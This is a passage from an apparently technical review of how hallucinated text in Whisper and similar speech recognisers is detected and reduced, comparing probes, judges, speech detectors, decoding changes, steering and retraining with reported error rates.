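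A detector of this kind also works on recognisers it was not trained on. Barański and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the transcripts of six recognisers and tested it on the seventh. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a hallucinated transcript as more suspicious than a clean one, averaged 82.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers trained on the tested recogniser's own transcripts averaged 82.9%.

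### Flagging transcripts without the correct text

Many detectors get much worse when the reference is gone. The table shows the results for large-v3 on HALAS.

| Detector | Needs the reference | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own three signals | No | 23.6% |
| Best prompted judge, reference removed | No | 32.8% |
| Text features, reference removed | No | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, original prompt | Yes | about 41% |
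| Best prompted judge | Yes | 58.7% |
| Probe of Whisper's decoder | No | 62.1% |
| Text features | Yes | 62.8% |
| Text features and probe combined | Yes | 68.3% |

Whisper's own signals are the average log-probability, the compression ratio and the no-speech probability. A classifier that used all three had an F1 of 23.6%, below the score of about 27% for flagging every clip. This test somewhat understates their usefulness, because only 18 of large-v3's transcripts in HALAS had a loop and the annotators excluded clips without speech. The signals should do better on long recordings with pauses.

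Other clues in the text are weak too. The best single one was characters per second, with an AUC of 68.2%, since invented text can make a transcript too long for the audio. Searching for Whisper's stock phrases was close to guessing, at 53.8%, because people on business calls often do say "thank you". The same list reaches 77.6% with a reference transcript, because a program can then check whether the speaker said the phrase.

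Another approach, used in the aphasia study, is to run the recogniser twice and treat any text that changes as a possible hallucination. *Automating Feedback Analysis in Surgical Training* (2024) used this method to label segments of surgical training recordings, then tested a filter that discards segments whose sound does not resemble the trainer's or trainee's voice. The filter caught 93.3% of the segments whose transcripts had changed, but its precision was only 6.3%, compared with about 4.4% for discarding every segment. The labels also miss hallucinations that are the same in both runs.

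### Reading the decoder's internal state

Whisper's decoder produces internal vectors as it transcribes, and a detector can use these without a reference transcript. Glazer and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes such vectors as input, to detect hallucinations from the vector at the end token. Using the vector from decoder layer 22, they reported 93.4% accuracy on audiobook recordings.

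Their task was easier than detecting hallucinations because they compared only error-free transcripts with those that had the highest WER, which they labelled hallucinations. Many of the high-WER transcripts were probably just bad mishearings, and the comparison left out the middling transcripts that make detection hard. Barański and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on HALAS and got an F1 of 53.1% using layer 21, and 56.1% using layers 2, 13 and 23 together.

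Jasiński and colleagues improved on this by feeding the vectors for every token in the transcript into a small recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions. The decoder's middle and later layers worked best, and no single layer stood out.

The paper gives two different F1 scores for this probe on the test clips. One passage gives 65.5%, but the same figure appears in the table of cross-validation results, for which the team repeatedly trained on part of the data and scored the rest. The best version in that table reaches 66.1%. The later comparison on the test clips and the conclusion both give 62.1%.

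The lower figure is the safer one. Hallucinations were also more common in cross-validation, at about one transcript in four, than in the test, at about one in seven. More hallucinations make high precision easier to reach, and precision was 68.1% in cross-validation and 58.1% in the test. At 62.1%, the probe is level with the text features that use the reference. The gap is less than one point, which is not meaningful with only about 115 hallucinations in the test.

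In ordinary use, hallucinations are much rarer than in HALAS, so precision would fall further. The probe wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean test transcripts. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained a hallucination, the probe would catch about 67 of them and also flag roughly 870 clean ones, so only about one flag in fourteen would be correct. The false-alarm rate may be lower on easier recordings, because the HALAS clips are difficult by design. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms, but the probe would miss more hallucinations.

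Probes need access to the model's internals, so they work for people who run Whisper themselves but not for customers of a closed transcription service. Aparin and colleagues found a related signal in the encoder and use it to steer the model rather than only flag its output.

Detectors of this type can also fail on different kinds of recordings. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* tested detectors on Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral, based on the idea that attention normally moves through the recording as the model writes but often returns to the beginning during a hallucination. The team trained classifiers on these patterns in parliamentary speeches. On similar speeches, the classifiers beat simple measures of the model's uncertainty, with F1 scores of up to 0.56 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.64 for Voxtral.

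On phone calls, the Qwen2-Audio detectors flagged 67% to 79% of transcripts, although only about 21% counted as hallucinated. The scores still ranked bad transcripts above good ones fairly well, so the team attributes the failure mainly to a threshold that no longer fitted. Resetting it would require some labelled phone calls. The switch to phone calls affected the Voxtral detector much less: it flagged about 27% of transcripts when 16% counted as hallucinated.

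Detection is not always harder on noisier audio. The three-layer probe that Barański and colleagues trained on HALAS had an F1 of 77.3% on speech with noise or silence added around it, higher than on HALAS itself. Invented text over a long gap is evidently easier to detect than one extra word in a sentence.

### Combining detectors, and what they all miss

Jasiński and colleagues also combined the probe with the text features. A simple classifier took the two detectors' probabilities and the length of the clip, and reached an F1 of 68.3%, the best in the study. The gain over the text features alone came from fewer false alarms, with precision rising from 54.4% to 71.0% while recall fell from 74.1% to 65.7%. Because the text features still need a reference transcript, the combination can help a researcher estimate how often a recogniser hallucinates on a test set, but it cannot screen transcripts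 in a hospital.

The team then compared the text features, the best judge and the probe on each hallucination in the test clips. All three caught the same 39% of the hallucinations, mostly invented phrases of several words. All three missed another 12%, almost all of which were single function words, such as "was" or "the".

Comparing texts can show that the output has an extra "the", but not whether the recogniser made it up or misheard a breath or slurred syllable. Such a word rarely changes the meaning, so a judge has little reason to flag it. The judge caught only 40% of single-word hallucinations, compared with 59% for the probe and 67% for the text features.

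According to the paper, the missed words are indistinguishable without the audio. That explains the failures of the two text-based methods better than those of the probe, which uses the decoder's vectors, and these depend on the audio. A single odd token may leave too small a trace in a whole transcript. The probe did better on long clips, with 75% recall on those over eight seconds. Most of the missed words probably do little harm, so a detector with a modest F1 may still catch most of the hallucinations that matter. The study does not break down its results by severity, although HALAS has severity grades that would allow this.

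### No tests on code-switched speech

No published study appears to have tested any of these detectors on speech that mixes languages. HALAS contains only English, SHALLOW's language tools are for English, and the attention study covers four languages but does not mix them. The probe results are only for large-v3.

The detectors may not work on code-switched speech, because Whisper fails differently on it. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* found that the decoder picks one language for the whole clip and often drops or translates the rest. HALAS annotators marked words that should not be in the transcript, so a detector trained on their labels has no examples where the error is missing speech. Dropped speech also lowers the number of characters per second, whereas HALAS associates hallucination with an unusually high number.

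A faithful translation is not a hallucination by the definition used here, but its WER is very high, so a classifier that relies on comparisons with the reference would be likely to flag it. A judge looking for fabricated content should accept it, provided that the judge is competent in both languages.

The list of stock phrases is the easiest part to extend. Jasiński and colleagues used a list collected with Whisper set to English, but Zolkepli has published 40,891 hallucinated phrases in 100 languages. A list that long would also match more phrases that people really say, so it would help most when there is a reference transcript.

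The attention study gives one reason to doubt that probes will carry over. Detectors trained on transcription flagged 84% to 90% of the output when applied to recognisers that were translating speech, although only 5% counted as hallucinated. Those recognisers had been asked to translate, which is different from Whisper translating half a sentence unprompted. But if attention patterns depend on the task, a detector trained on English transcripts could wrongly flag unwanted translation as invented text.

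## Fixes that leave the model unchanged

Developers can reduce hallucination without retraining Whisper by changing the audio it receives, the way its decoder chooses tokens, or the text that stays in the transcript afterwards. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, the Krakow team tried fixes at all three points on the same kind of recording, English sentences with sounds added around them. The team counted a file as hallucinated if its transcript contained a loop or a stock phrase from their list.

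| Fix | Hallucinated files, noise around the speech | WER, noise around the speech | WER, noise under the speech too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Silence threshold of 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 12.5% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Silero speech detector | 0.2% | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Loop removal and phrase list | 0.0% | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero, loop removal and phrase list | 0.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

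The two zeros mean little because the filter deletes exactly what the team counted. Word error rate (WER) is a better measure, and even with the best combination it stayed well above the zero that Whisper scored on the sentences alone. The team also tried a noise-removal program, which did not help.

### Removing silence before decoding

A voice activity detector estimates, many times a second, the probability that someone is speaking. The program keeps the stretches that pass a threshold and discards the rest, so Whisper never receives most of the pauses where it would invent text. The choice of detector matters a lot, as the table shows for Silero and WebRTC.

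Bain, Huh and colleagues (2023), in *WhisperX*, also use the detector to set where each window begins and ends, instead of relying on Whisper's time markers. If a stretch of speech runs past 30 seconds, their program cuts it at the point between 15 and 30 seconds where the speech score is lowest, probably a pause. It then merges short neighbouring stretches into chunks of up to 30 seconds, because Whisper does better with more context. Whisper transcribes each chunk separately, without the text of the one before.

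With large-v2, WhisperX lowered the WER from 10.5% to 9.7% on 11 TED talks and from 12.5% to 11.8% on a set of YouTube videos. Insertions fell by one percentage point on both. The number of repeated five-word phrases fell from 221 to 189 on the talks and from 131 to 75 on the videos. The plain Whisper runs also did not condition on previous text, so that setting does not explain the gain. WhisperX was also nearly twelve times as fast, because it can process chunks in parallel. The accuracy gains are much smaller than the Krakow team's, presumably because a TED talk has few long gaps.

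The drawback is that Whisper cannot transcribe speech that the detector discards, most obviously quiet speech. In the dictation study *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Silero classified only 37% of the 32-millisecond slices of whispered speech as speech, while TEN, another open detector, classified 79% correctly. Even with Silero's threshold lowered to 0.2, the WER on whispers was still 41.1%, compared with 10.0% to 10.7% for TEN at every threshold tested. TEN did not mistake steady noise for speech more often than Silero did, but it let through more background conversation.

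TEN generally performs poorly when other people are talking. *Window Size Matters* (2026) compares detectors on 7.1 hours of read speech with added noise. TEN had an AUC of 0.917 overall, where 0.5 is guessing, but it was close to guessing when background voices were louder than the speaker. A detector this inaccurate may drop the speaker's words or keep other people's. Silero matched TEN on slices of about 32 milliseconds, the length it was designed for, but its AUC fell to 0.63 on 20-millisecond slices. The drop may be due to how the test padded the short slices, but a developer could easily make the same mistake.

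Detectors also make the opposite error and pass noise to Whisper as speech. Wang and colleagues cite a low accuracy for one version of Silero, which suggests this problem. The Krakow team got a far better result, perhaps because the sounds they added were about 9 decibels quieter than the speech.

Mishra, Bolla and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, describe a captioning system for Warner Bros. Discovery's television programmes that gives rejected audio more chances. The system first separates voices from music and effects. A detector then goes over the programme, and whatever it rejects goes through up to three more passes with looser settings. If all four passes reject a stretch, it reaches Whisper only if it meets three conditions:

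- It lasts between 0.3 and 20 seconds.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro finds at least one intelligible word, or part of one, in it.
- Silero finds at least a quarter of a second of speech in it.

On 100 programmes, this system left out 19.1 words per thousand and had a WER of 5.4%, compared with 28.8 and 7.0% for WhisperX. On public collections of interviews, company calls and podcasts, omissions also fell by 11 to 12 words per thousand, but insertions rose by 3 to 7 and WER improved by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. More permissive detection recovers speech but also lets in more audio that produces spurious words. The team did not switch the stages off one at a time, so the detector's share of the improvement is unknown.

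Mishra and colleagues think it is worth accepting more spurious words in exchange for fewer missing ones, because an editor has to listen to the recording to find a missing word but can often delete a spurious one on sight. Professional captioners took 222 minutes to correct the new system's transcript of an hour of programme, against 254 minutes for WhisperX's. This argument assumes that somebody checks the transcript. In a medical note that nobody compares with the recording, an invented sentence may well be worse than a missing one.

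The dictation team ran one Whisper set-up on two-language recordings, but only with its speech detector on, so the result does not show what the detector changed. The other detector studies here did not use code-switched speech. A detector is unlikely to stop Whisper from translating or dropping the second language, because both languages are speech. Cutting at pauses could help if the speaker changed language at a pause and each piece then got the correct language token. But WhisperX merges short pieces into one chunk, which would put the two languages back together. Mishra and colleagues' system would make transcripts of mixed speech worse, because it deletes every stretch it does not classify as English. It also does not try to transcribe overlapping speakers.

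### Beam size, silence threshold and previous text

The Krakow team got the fewest hallucinations with greedy decoding, which is a beam size of 1. With noise only around the speech, a beam of 3 did about as badly as a beam of 5. With noise under the speech as well, the hallucination rate rose from 20.3% for greedy decoding to 37.4% for a beam of 5. Beam search looks for the most probable transcript overall, and a stock phrase can be very probable. Greedy decoding was already the default in the team's setup, so switching to it only helps people whose software uses a wider beam.

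Beam search doesn't always reduce errors. *Whisper-CD* (Ahn, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested large-v3-turbo on long recordings. With a beam of 5, the word error rate (WER) fell from 38.8% to 22.7% on CORAAL, a collection of interviews with speakers of African American English, but rose from 12.9% to 17.5% on TED talks.

OpenAI's program also has a hallucination silence threshold, which makes it skip silences longer than a chosen number of seconds. This setting is separate from the check on the no-speech probability. The Krakow team tried values from 1 to 20 seconds, and the share of hallucinated files fell steadily from 17.8% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% without the setting. They call this a slight improvement, but the 20-second threshold also cut the WER from 104.8% to 39.8%. The WER probably fell much more because the setting removes many of the long loops. A loop of several hundred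 words adds far more errors than one stray phrase, but each counts as one hallucinated file.

Switching off conditioning on previous text stops a loop or invented sentence in one window from influencing the next. Ahn and colleagues found that conditioning raised large-v3's WER by more than 190 points on CORAAL and more than 500 points on Earnings-22, the company calls. They had switched off the retries at higher temperatures, which normally break loops, so the effect should be much smaller in OpenAI's program. Radford and colleagues found that conditioning lowered the average WER only slightly when retries were on. Switching it off therefore does little harm on average, and is safer in software without retries. These tests used long recordings of speech and did not include clips without speech or speech that mixes languages.

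### Contrastive decoding

Ahn and colleagues wanted to keep the previous text, because it can help with names and unclear words, while stopping errors from spreading. Their method, Whisper-CD, runs the decoder on the real audio and on three damaged copies of it. If a token scores highly even when the audio is damaged, the score probably comes from the decoder prior, so the method lowers it. The three copies are:

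- the audio with random noise added, 10 decibels quieter than the original
- a completely blank spectrogram
- the audio shifted seven seconds earlier, so that the sound no longer lines up with the text written so far

At each step, every possible token has a score *s* from the real audio and scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ from the damaged copies. The new score is

(1 + *α*) *s* − *α* log[(exp *s*₁ + exp *s*₂ + exp *s*₃) / 3]

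where *α* sets the strength of the correction. The exponentials make the highest of the three damaged scores count most.

In an invented example with only the blank copy and *α* = 1, "thanks" scores 5 on the real audio and 6 on the blank copy, while "tomorrow" scores 4.5 on the real audio and 2 on the blank copy. Greedy decoding would output "thanks". The new scores are 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 for "thanks" and 2 × 4.5 − 2 = 7 for "tomorrow", so the decoder outputs "tomorrow".

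Ahn and colleagues tested the method on five collections of long English recordings, with conditioning on previous text turned on and retries turned off. The table gives the WER before and after applying the method.

| Recordings | Large-v3 | Large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| CORAAL interviews | 208.8% → 45.8% | 38.8% → 14.4% |
| Parliamentary speeches | 45.0% → 19.9% | 30.6% → 25.7% |
| Earnings-22 company calls | 520.9% → 57.1% | 33.3% → 16.2% |
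| TED talks | 66.4% → 25.6% | 12.9% → 10.1% |
| Podcasts | 173.7% → 21.4% | 19.8% → 14.8% |

Contrastive decoding lowers WER substantially, but for large-v3, simply turning off conditioning on previous text works better. If that conditioning adds more than 190 points to WER on CORAAL and more than 500 on Earnings-22, then large-v3 without it must have a WER below about 19% and 21%, respectively. With contrastive decoding, its WER was 45.8% and 57.1%. Ahn and colleagues suggest that once large-v3 is deep in a loop, it scores the repeated words too highly for the correction to override. They do not report turbo's WER without previous text, so the two fixes cannot be compared for that model.

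The turbo figures are also slightly optimistic, because on three of the collections they match the best result from several values of *α* that the team tried on the same recordings. The best value was different for each collection. With *α* fixed at 1, the WER was 14.4% on CORAAL, 17.7% on Earnings-22 and 11.7% on the TED talks, still lower than with ordinary decoding on all three.

The choice of damaged copies also affects accuracy. Using the blank copy alone halved the WER on CORAAL but raised it from 12.9% to 21.6% on the TED talks. Plausibly, the model also gives high scores to ordinary words when the recording is blank, so the correction penalises those words even when people say them.

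Contrastive decoding slowed turbo from about 169 to 144 tokens a second, while beam search slowed it to about 99. Ahn and colleagues did not count hallucinations separately, and they did not test code-switched speech or clips without speech.

### Reranking likely words by sound

Kuang and colleagues published a more cautious method in August 2026. Their likelihood-constrained acoustic reranking intervenes only when the model is close to undecided between tokens. They built it for recognisers that feed audio into a large language model, and it targets unwanted translation as well as invented text. It chooses each token in three steps:

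1. The program keeps only the tokens whose log-probability is within 0.60 of the most probable one. These tokens are at least 54.9% as probable as the favourite.
2. It takes the attention weights from the model's last four layers, averages them, and uses the result to compute a weighted average of the audio vectors. This average represents the sound that the model is drawing on at that moment.
3. It multiplies the averaged vector by the matrix that normally turns the model's internal state into token scores. The surviving token with the highest score wins.

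Suppose somebody says "meeting" in a Chinese sentence, and the model gives the Chinese word 会议 a probability of 50% and "meeting" 30%. "Meeting" is 60% as probable as 会议, so it passes the first step and can then be chosen on sound. If its probability were 20%, it would be only 40% as probable, and the model would still output 会议.

The method changed about 4% of tokens for the recogniser Qwen3-ASR. The limit in the first step is essential, because choosing among all tokens by sound alone raised the WER by more than 600 points.

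The team tested the method on two sets of 500 Mandarin-English utterances, one synthetic and one drawn from existing collections such as ASCEND and CS-Dialogue. There were three kinds of trial: the mixed speech alone, the speech with a conflicting written instruction, and the speech with a conflicting spoken one, such as "please translate". For each of four recognisers, the team collected outputs that a language model had labelled as translation or transliteration, obedience to an instruction, a sustained loop, or loss of most of the speech.

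A person checked 400 of these labels and agreed with 373. The team selected cases in which a recogniser had already failed, so the results do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

The method removed the failure label from 3,997 of 8,800 outputs, or 45%. Only 1,152 outputs, 13% of the original failures, became accurate, with an error rate of 10% or less. Another 2,080 became ordinary recognition errors, and 765 still contained a hallucination when compared with the reference, sometimes of a different kind. On synthetic speech, 51.5% of the removed failures became accurate, against 17.3% on real recordings. Kuang and colleagues do not report separate results for translation, loops and lost speech. The method never overrides the decision to stop writing, so it can prevent lost speech only by changing an earlier word.

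Error rates on ordinary speech, measured on English audiobooks and Mandarin recordings, rose or fell by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Kuang and colleagues compared decoding with and without the method on code-switched speech, but not on Whisper or on clips without speech. Recognisers built on language models convert audio vectors into the form the language model takes as input, which is probably why the language model's output matrix gives useful scores for them. Whisper's decoder only reads audio vectors through cross-attention, so its output matrix might not give useful scores for them, and the method may need changes to work on Whisper.

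### Deleting loops and stock phrases

The Krakow team's Bag of Hallucinations is a list of phrases that Whisper often output for recordings without speech. To avoid deleting ordinary English, the team kept only phrases that appeared more than four times and had a log-probability below −10 under a separate language model. "Thanks for watching" scored −13.3 and was included, but "Thank you", Whisper's most frequent hallucination, scored −9.2 and was left out.

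The filter first reduces each loop to a single copy, then searches the transcript for the listed phrases. Another recogniser then tests whether the sounds of a matched phrase fit the audio. If the sounds have a low probability or an unusual length, the phrase is probably invented. This check takes extra computation because it processes the recording again.

The filter cut the WER from 104.8% to 17.1%, and most of the remaining errors may be invented text that is not on the list. Silero alone did better, at 8.0%, and using both lowered the WER to 6.5%. The test used English speech with noise around or under it and included no code-switched speech. An English list would also miss Spanish phrases such as "gracias por ver el video".

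The main objection to a phrase list is that it can delete things people really said, such as a video presenter's "thanks for watching". The Krakow team suggest adapting the list to the job. A hospital can delete "subtitles by" without checking, because a doctor dictating notes will hardly ever say it. The team do not report how many genuine phrases their filter removed.

Zolkepli measured how often Whisper's output exactly matches a phrase on the much longer multilingual list. On clips in which a speech detector found no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of turbo's matched. On clips with speech from the same collection, the share was between 18% and 22%. Some of those matches may also be hallucinations, but deleting them all would probably remove a lot of real speech. Zolkepli concludes that a phrase list works only once the clip is known to contain no speech.

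If a clip is certainly blank, a program can delete all of its text without using a list of known hallucinations. The list is more useful as an additional check when the speech detector's result is uncertain. For example, a program could delete "thanks for watching" only where the detector also finds little or no speech.

Loop removal can also delete real speech, because people repeat themselves. Mishra and colleagues' captioning system looks for a phrase that occurs at least six times in a row, so it leaves "no no no" alone. It also requires further evidence, such as the run covering at least 70% of the transcript. When it finds a loop, it decodes the original audio again instead of editing the text, because deleting the repeats would not recover any words the loop had replaced.

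The system first retries the whole segment at higher temperatures. If the loop remains, it splits the audio near where the loop began and transcribes the two parts separately. If no split works, it keeps the original transcript, so a failed repair does not delete words. In 60 hours of English television, it flagged 55 of 9,001 segments. The first retry produced loop-free transcripts for 37 of them, but nobody checked whether those transcripts were correct.

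### Software that hides the settings

Several of these fixes depend on settings that not every program offers. vLLM lacks Whisper's three thresholds and its setting for previous text. vLLM's transcription documentation, *Speech to Text APIs*, lists beam search but describes it as "highly inefficient" for models such as Whisper. According to the same page, if the temperature is set to 0, vLLM raises it automatically until certain thresholds are met, but a comment in vLLM's published request code marks this feature as still to be done.

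A developer can rebuild some of this outside the server. vLLM returns the average log-probability and compression ratio for each segment, so a program can resend any segment that fails Whisper's usual checks at a higher temperature. It can't rebuild the silence check, because vLLM doesn't return the no-speech probability. vLLM also offers penalties on repeated tokens, which might stop loops but could also suppress words the speaker did repeat. Zolkepli has designed a test of these penalties but has not run it.

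Speech detectors run before the server and phrase lists run after it, so both work with any server. Contrastive decoding and reranking change how the decoder chooses each token, so a developer would have to modify the server to use them.

Other services, such as Cloudflare's hosted Whisper, let developers set the beam size, the thresholds and conditioning on previous text. By default, Cloudflare uses a beam size of 5, the size at which the Krakow team found the most hallucinations, and leaves conditioning on, although it notes that turning conditioning off may prevent loops.

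## Fixes that change the model's activations or weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the vectors it computes from a particular recording. Developers who run Whisper themselves can edit its activations during transcription or change its weights through further training.

### Steering the encoder

Aparin and colleagues edit the encoder's vectors before the decoder starts writing. Each vector in large-v3 has 1,280 numbers, and any one of them may reflect several properties of the sound. Their method, published in June 2026, passes each vector through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites it as 10,240 numbers, called features, of which only 50 are active, and then rebuilds the original vector from them. Ideally each feature stands for one property of the sound, so that changing one feature leaves the other properties unchanged.

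To find the features that matter, the team trained a classifier on 61,896 clips of noise and other sounds. It predicted from the features whether a clip would get past Whisper's silence check. For large-v3 they kept the ten features with the largest weights in the classifier, and changed each one by the rule

*z*′ = *z* + *α* *s* *m*

where *z* is the feature's current value, *m* is its average value over a reference collection, and *α* is the strength of the steering. The sign *s* is −1 for a feature that goes with text getting through and +1 for one that goes with rejection. With *α* = 5, a feature whose average is 0.2 moves up or down by 1. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector, and Whisper carries on as usual.

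The test set had 26,963 clips from UrbanSound8K, WHAM! and FSD50K. The table gives results for large-v3, with English error rates on the clean and harder parts of LibriSpeech.

| Steered layers | Clips that pass the silence check | WER, clean English | WER, harder English | CER, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 9.29% |
| Last layer (32) | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 42.87% |
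| Layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 59.92% |

The paper's headline result is a hallucination rate of 27.33%, but steering the last layer alone comes within two percentage points of that and reduces English accuracy much less. A simpler kind of steering, which skips the autoencoder and shifts each vector by the average difference between the two kinds of clip, lowered the hallucination rate only to 82.37% and nearly doubled the word error rate (WER) on clean English.

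Mandarin recognition gets much worse in both settings, partly because of the autoencoder itself. When the team passed the vectors through it without steering, the Mandarin character error rate (CER) rose to 19.09%, averaged over the encoder's layers. They suggest that the autoencoder saw no Chinese speech in training. A multilingual autoencoder might do better, but for now the method suits only English, and it would presumably harm recognition of speech that mixes English with Mandarin.

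The 27.33% also excludes the clips that Whisper's silence check rejects. The study does not report how many of those clips produced text that the check removed, and a server without the check, such as vLLM, might output that text.

### Projection in the decoder

Hallucination space projection, which Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala published in September 2026, works on the decoder instead. They ran Whisper on 1,200 clips from ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, and recorded the decoder's vectors at each layer. They then paired clips for which Whisper had produced text with clips it had correctly rejected, and subtracted one clip's vectors from the other's. Since both clips in a pair contain only noise, the difference should mostly reflect what happens in the decoder when Whisper invents text.

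A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the few directions along which these differences are largest. While Whisper transcribes, the program removes the part of each vector that lies along them:

*h*′ = *h* − *α* P(*h*)

Here P(*h*) is the part of the vector *h* along those directions, and *α* is the strength. If a vector were (3, 4) and the only direction were (1, 0), full strength would leave (0, 4). For large-v3, the best setting was four directions at layer 28 of the decoder's 32 layers, at full strength.

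The edit raises the no-speech probability on noise, so more clips exceed Whisper's threshold of 0.6 and the program discards their text. It also raises that probability for some real speech, so Whisper first decodes normally, and the program decodes again with the projection only if the no-speech probability was at least 0.05. The next table shows the results for large-v3 on sounds not used to find the directions.

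| Projection | ESC-50, clips with text left | UrbanSound8K, clips with text left | WER, clean English | Clean English clips rejected as silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.25% | 76.08% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Gated | 8.38% | 2.74% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| On every clip | 1.50% | 0.87% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

The gated version discards about 75 of 2,620 clearly read audiobook sentences, which is a lot for easy speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala reply that, instead of deleting rejected clips, a program can flag them for a person to check. That person would also receive all the rejected noise.

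Gated projection compares poorly with a speech detector overall. Across three sound collections, it left text on 4.09% of clips on average, against 5.24% for the detector in WhisperX. But on the clean sentences its WER was 6.17%, against 2.67% for WhisperX, which rejected none of them. Projection avoids running a second program, but that benefit is small compared with the loss of accuracy.

Simply lowering Whisper medium's silence threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut its average hallucination rate from 29.49% to 13.08%, while the average WER rose only from 5.48% to 5.77%. Projection at the usual threshold cut the hallucination rate more, to 5.09%, but raised the WER to 8.58%.

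### Retraining three attention heads

Wang and colleagues changed Whisper's weights. They found that three of the decoder's twenty self-attention heads account for most of the text that large-v3 writes over city noise. They switched off the heads one at a time and ran UrbanSound8K after each change. The emission rate, the share of clips for which the model wrote text, fell for eight of the heads, and it fell by more than 30% without head 1. They describe the other twelve as robust because the rate rose without them, but it started at 99.97%, so it could have risen by at most about three clips in 8,732.

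The heads also interact. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together lowered the hallucination rate less than switching off head 1 alone. Switching off a fourth head in addition to the best three raised the rate to 28.91% and the WER on clean audiobooks to 15.87%.

Switching heads off removes whatever else they do, so the team retrained them instead. They made Calm-Whisper by training only heads 1, 6 and 11 in each decoder layer, using 105 hours of noise, music and other sounds with blank transcripts. For comparison, they trained the whole decoder on the same clips.

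| Model | Emission rate, UrbanSound8K | WER, clean English | WER, harder English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3 | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads, 3 passes through the data | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Three heads, 5 passes (Calm-Whisper) | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The decoder in the last row was trained only on blank transcripts, and it apparently writes almost nothing for any speaker. Training three attention heads avoids this, and the number of clips with hallucinations longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91.

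Of the fixes so far, Calm-Whisper reduces accuracy on English speech the least. Aparin and colleagues describe their steering as approaching Calm-Whisper's hallucination rate, with hallucinations on 19.88% of UrbanSound8K clips against 15.51%. But Wang and colleagues count any output from Calm-Whisper as a hallucination, whereas the steering figure leaves out clips that the silence check rejects. Counting both the same way would probably widen the gap.

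The evidence for Calm-Whisper has weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on UrbanSound8K, tracked the number of passes on it, and reported the result on the same clips. They tested speech only on English audiobooks, where a tendency to leave speech untranscribed would be hardest to notice. Faint or hesitant speech would be a better test. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala could not rerun the model because they found no public copy.

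### How to recognise a mute model

A model that never outputs text would score perfectly on any hallucination test made only of noise. Zolkepli therefore also measures phrase recovery, the share of spoken phrases that a model transcribes. The test has 6,267 synthetic clips in 83 languages, each containing a spoken stock phrase of the kind Whisper hallucinates.

Zolkepli cites, as a warning, a version of large-v3-turbo that Mesolitica, a Malaysian developer, trained on Malay speech and a large amount of AudioSet audio. This version wrote words on 16.7% of the silent clips and 9.3% of the other sounds, compared with 59.5% and 80.7% for turbo. But its phrase recovery was 41.1%, compared with 68.0% for turbo, and it wrote nothing on 58.0% of clips of someone repeating a word or phrase.

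Zolkepli concludes that the model learned a general bias against producing text. The blank transcripts for repeated speech support this. The phrase recovery figure is harder to interpret, because nearly all the phrases are in languages other than English and the model had specialised in Malay. Its CER on a typical FLEURS language was 1.26. A blank transcript would score 1.00, so the model must have produced a good deal of wrong text. It probably missed some phrases because it had forgotten the languages, not because it produced no text.

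### Training on phrases that people really say

Zolkepli's remedy is to train Whisper to output nothing for music and to transcribe "thank you for watching" when someone actually says it.

The spoken examples came from Zolkepli's multilingual list of invented phrases. Most had appeared only once and were fragments, so Zolkepli kept the 3,882 that had appeared at least twice. Speech synthesisers read them aloud, and Zolkepli kept only the clips in which Whisper large-v3 could recognise the phrase and which lasted about as long as the phrase should take. This left 22,845 clips for training and the 6,267 for testing.

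The experiment then trained large-v3 in 33 ways, each of them twice. Thirty of the ways used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. They varied the size of the matrices, the learning rate and the parts of the network that received them. The other three trained all 1.57 billion weights. Within each pair, the only difference was the training data:

- One model learned from 36,183 clips, of which 77% contained no speech and had a blank transcript. The rest were mostly Malay speech, with some clips of repeated speech.
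- The other learned from the same clips plus the 22,845 spoken phrases, which lowered the blank share to 47%.

Every run used 16,000 clips. The table shows the original model and two of the pairs. The first column of numbers is based on 4,421 real clips in which a speech detector found no speech, and the last column is an average over 58 FLEURS languages.

| Model | Words written on real clips without speech | Phrase recovery | WER, English audiobooks | CER, 58 languages |
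|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 0.305 |
| Pair 1, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 0.680 |
| Pair 1, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 0.398 |
| Pair 2, without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 0.839 |
| Pair 2, with spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 0.464 |

Zolkepli recommends the Pair 1 model with the spoken phrases, which wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips, down from 61.9%. Without the phrases, the same settings produced a model that wrote much less but left out nearly half of what people said. The problem is worst in Pair 2.

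But those two were exceptions. In 30 of the 33 runs without spoken phrases, the model still wrote words on 80% to 98% of the clips without speech, while phrase recovery fell to between 54% and 60%. These models got worse at transcribing and hardly any quieter, so "mute" does not describe them. The remaining run, which Zolkepli kept in the count, failed to learn at all and recovered no phrases.

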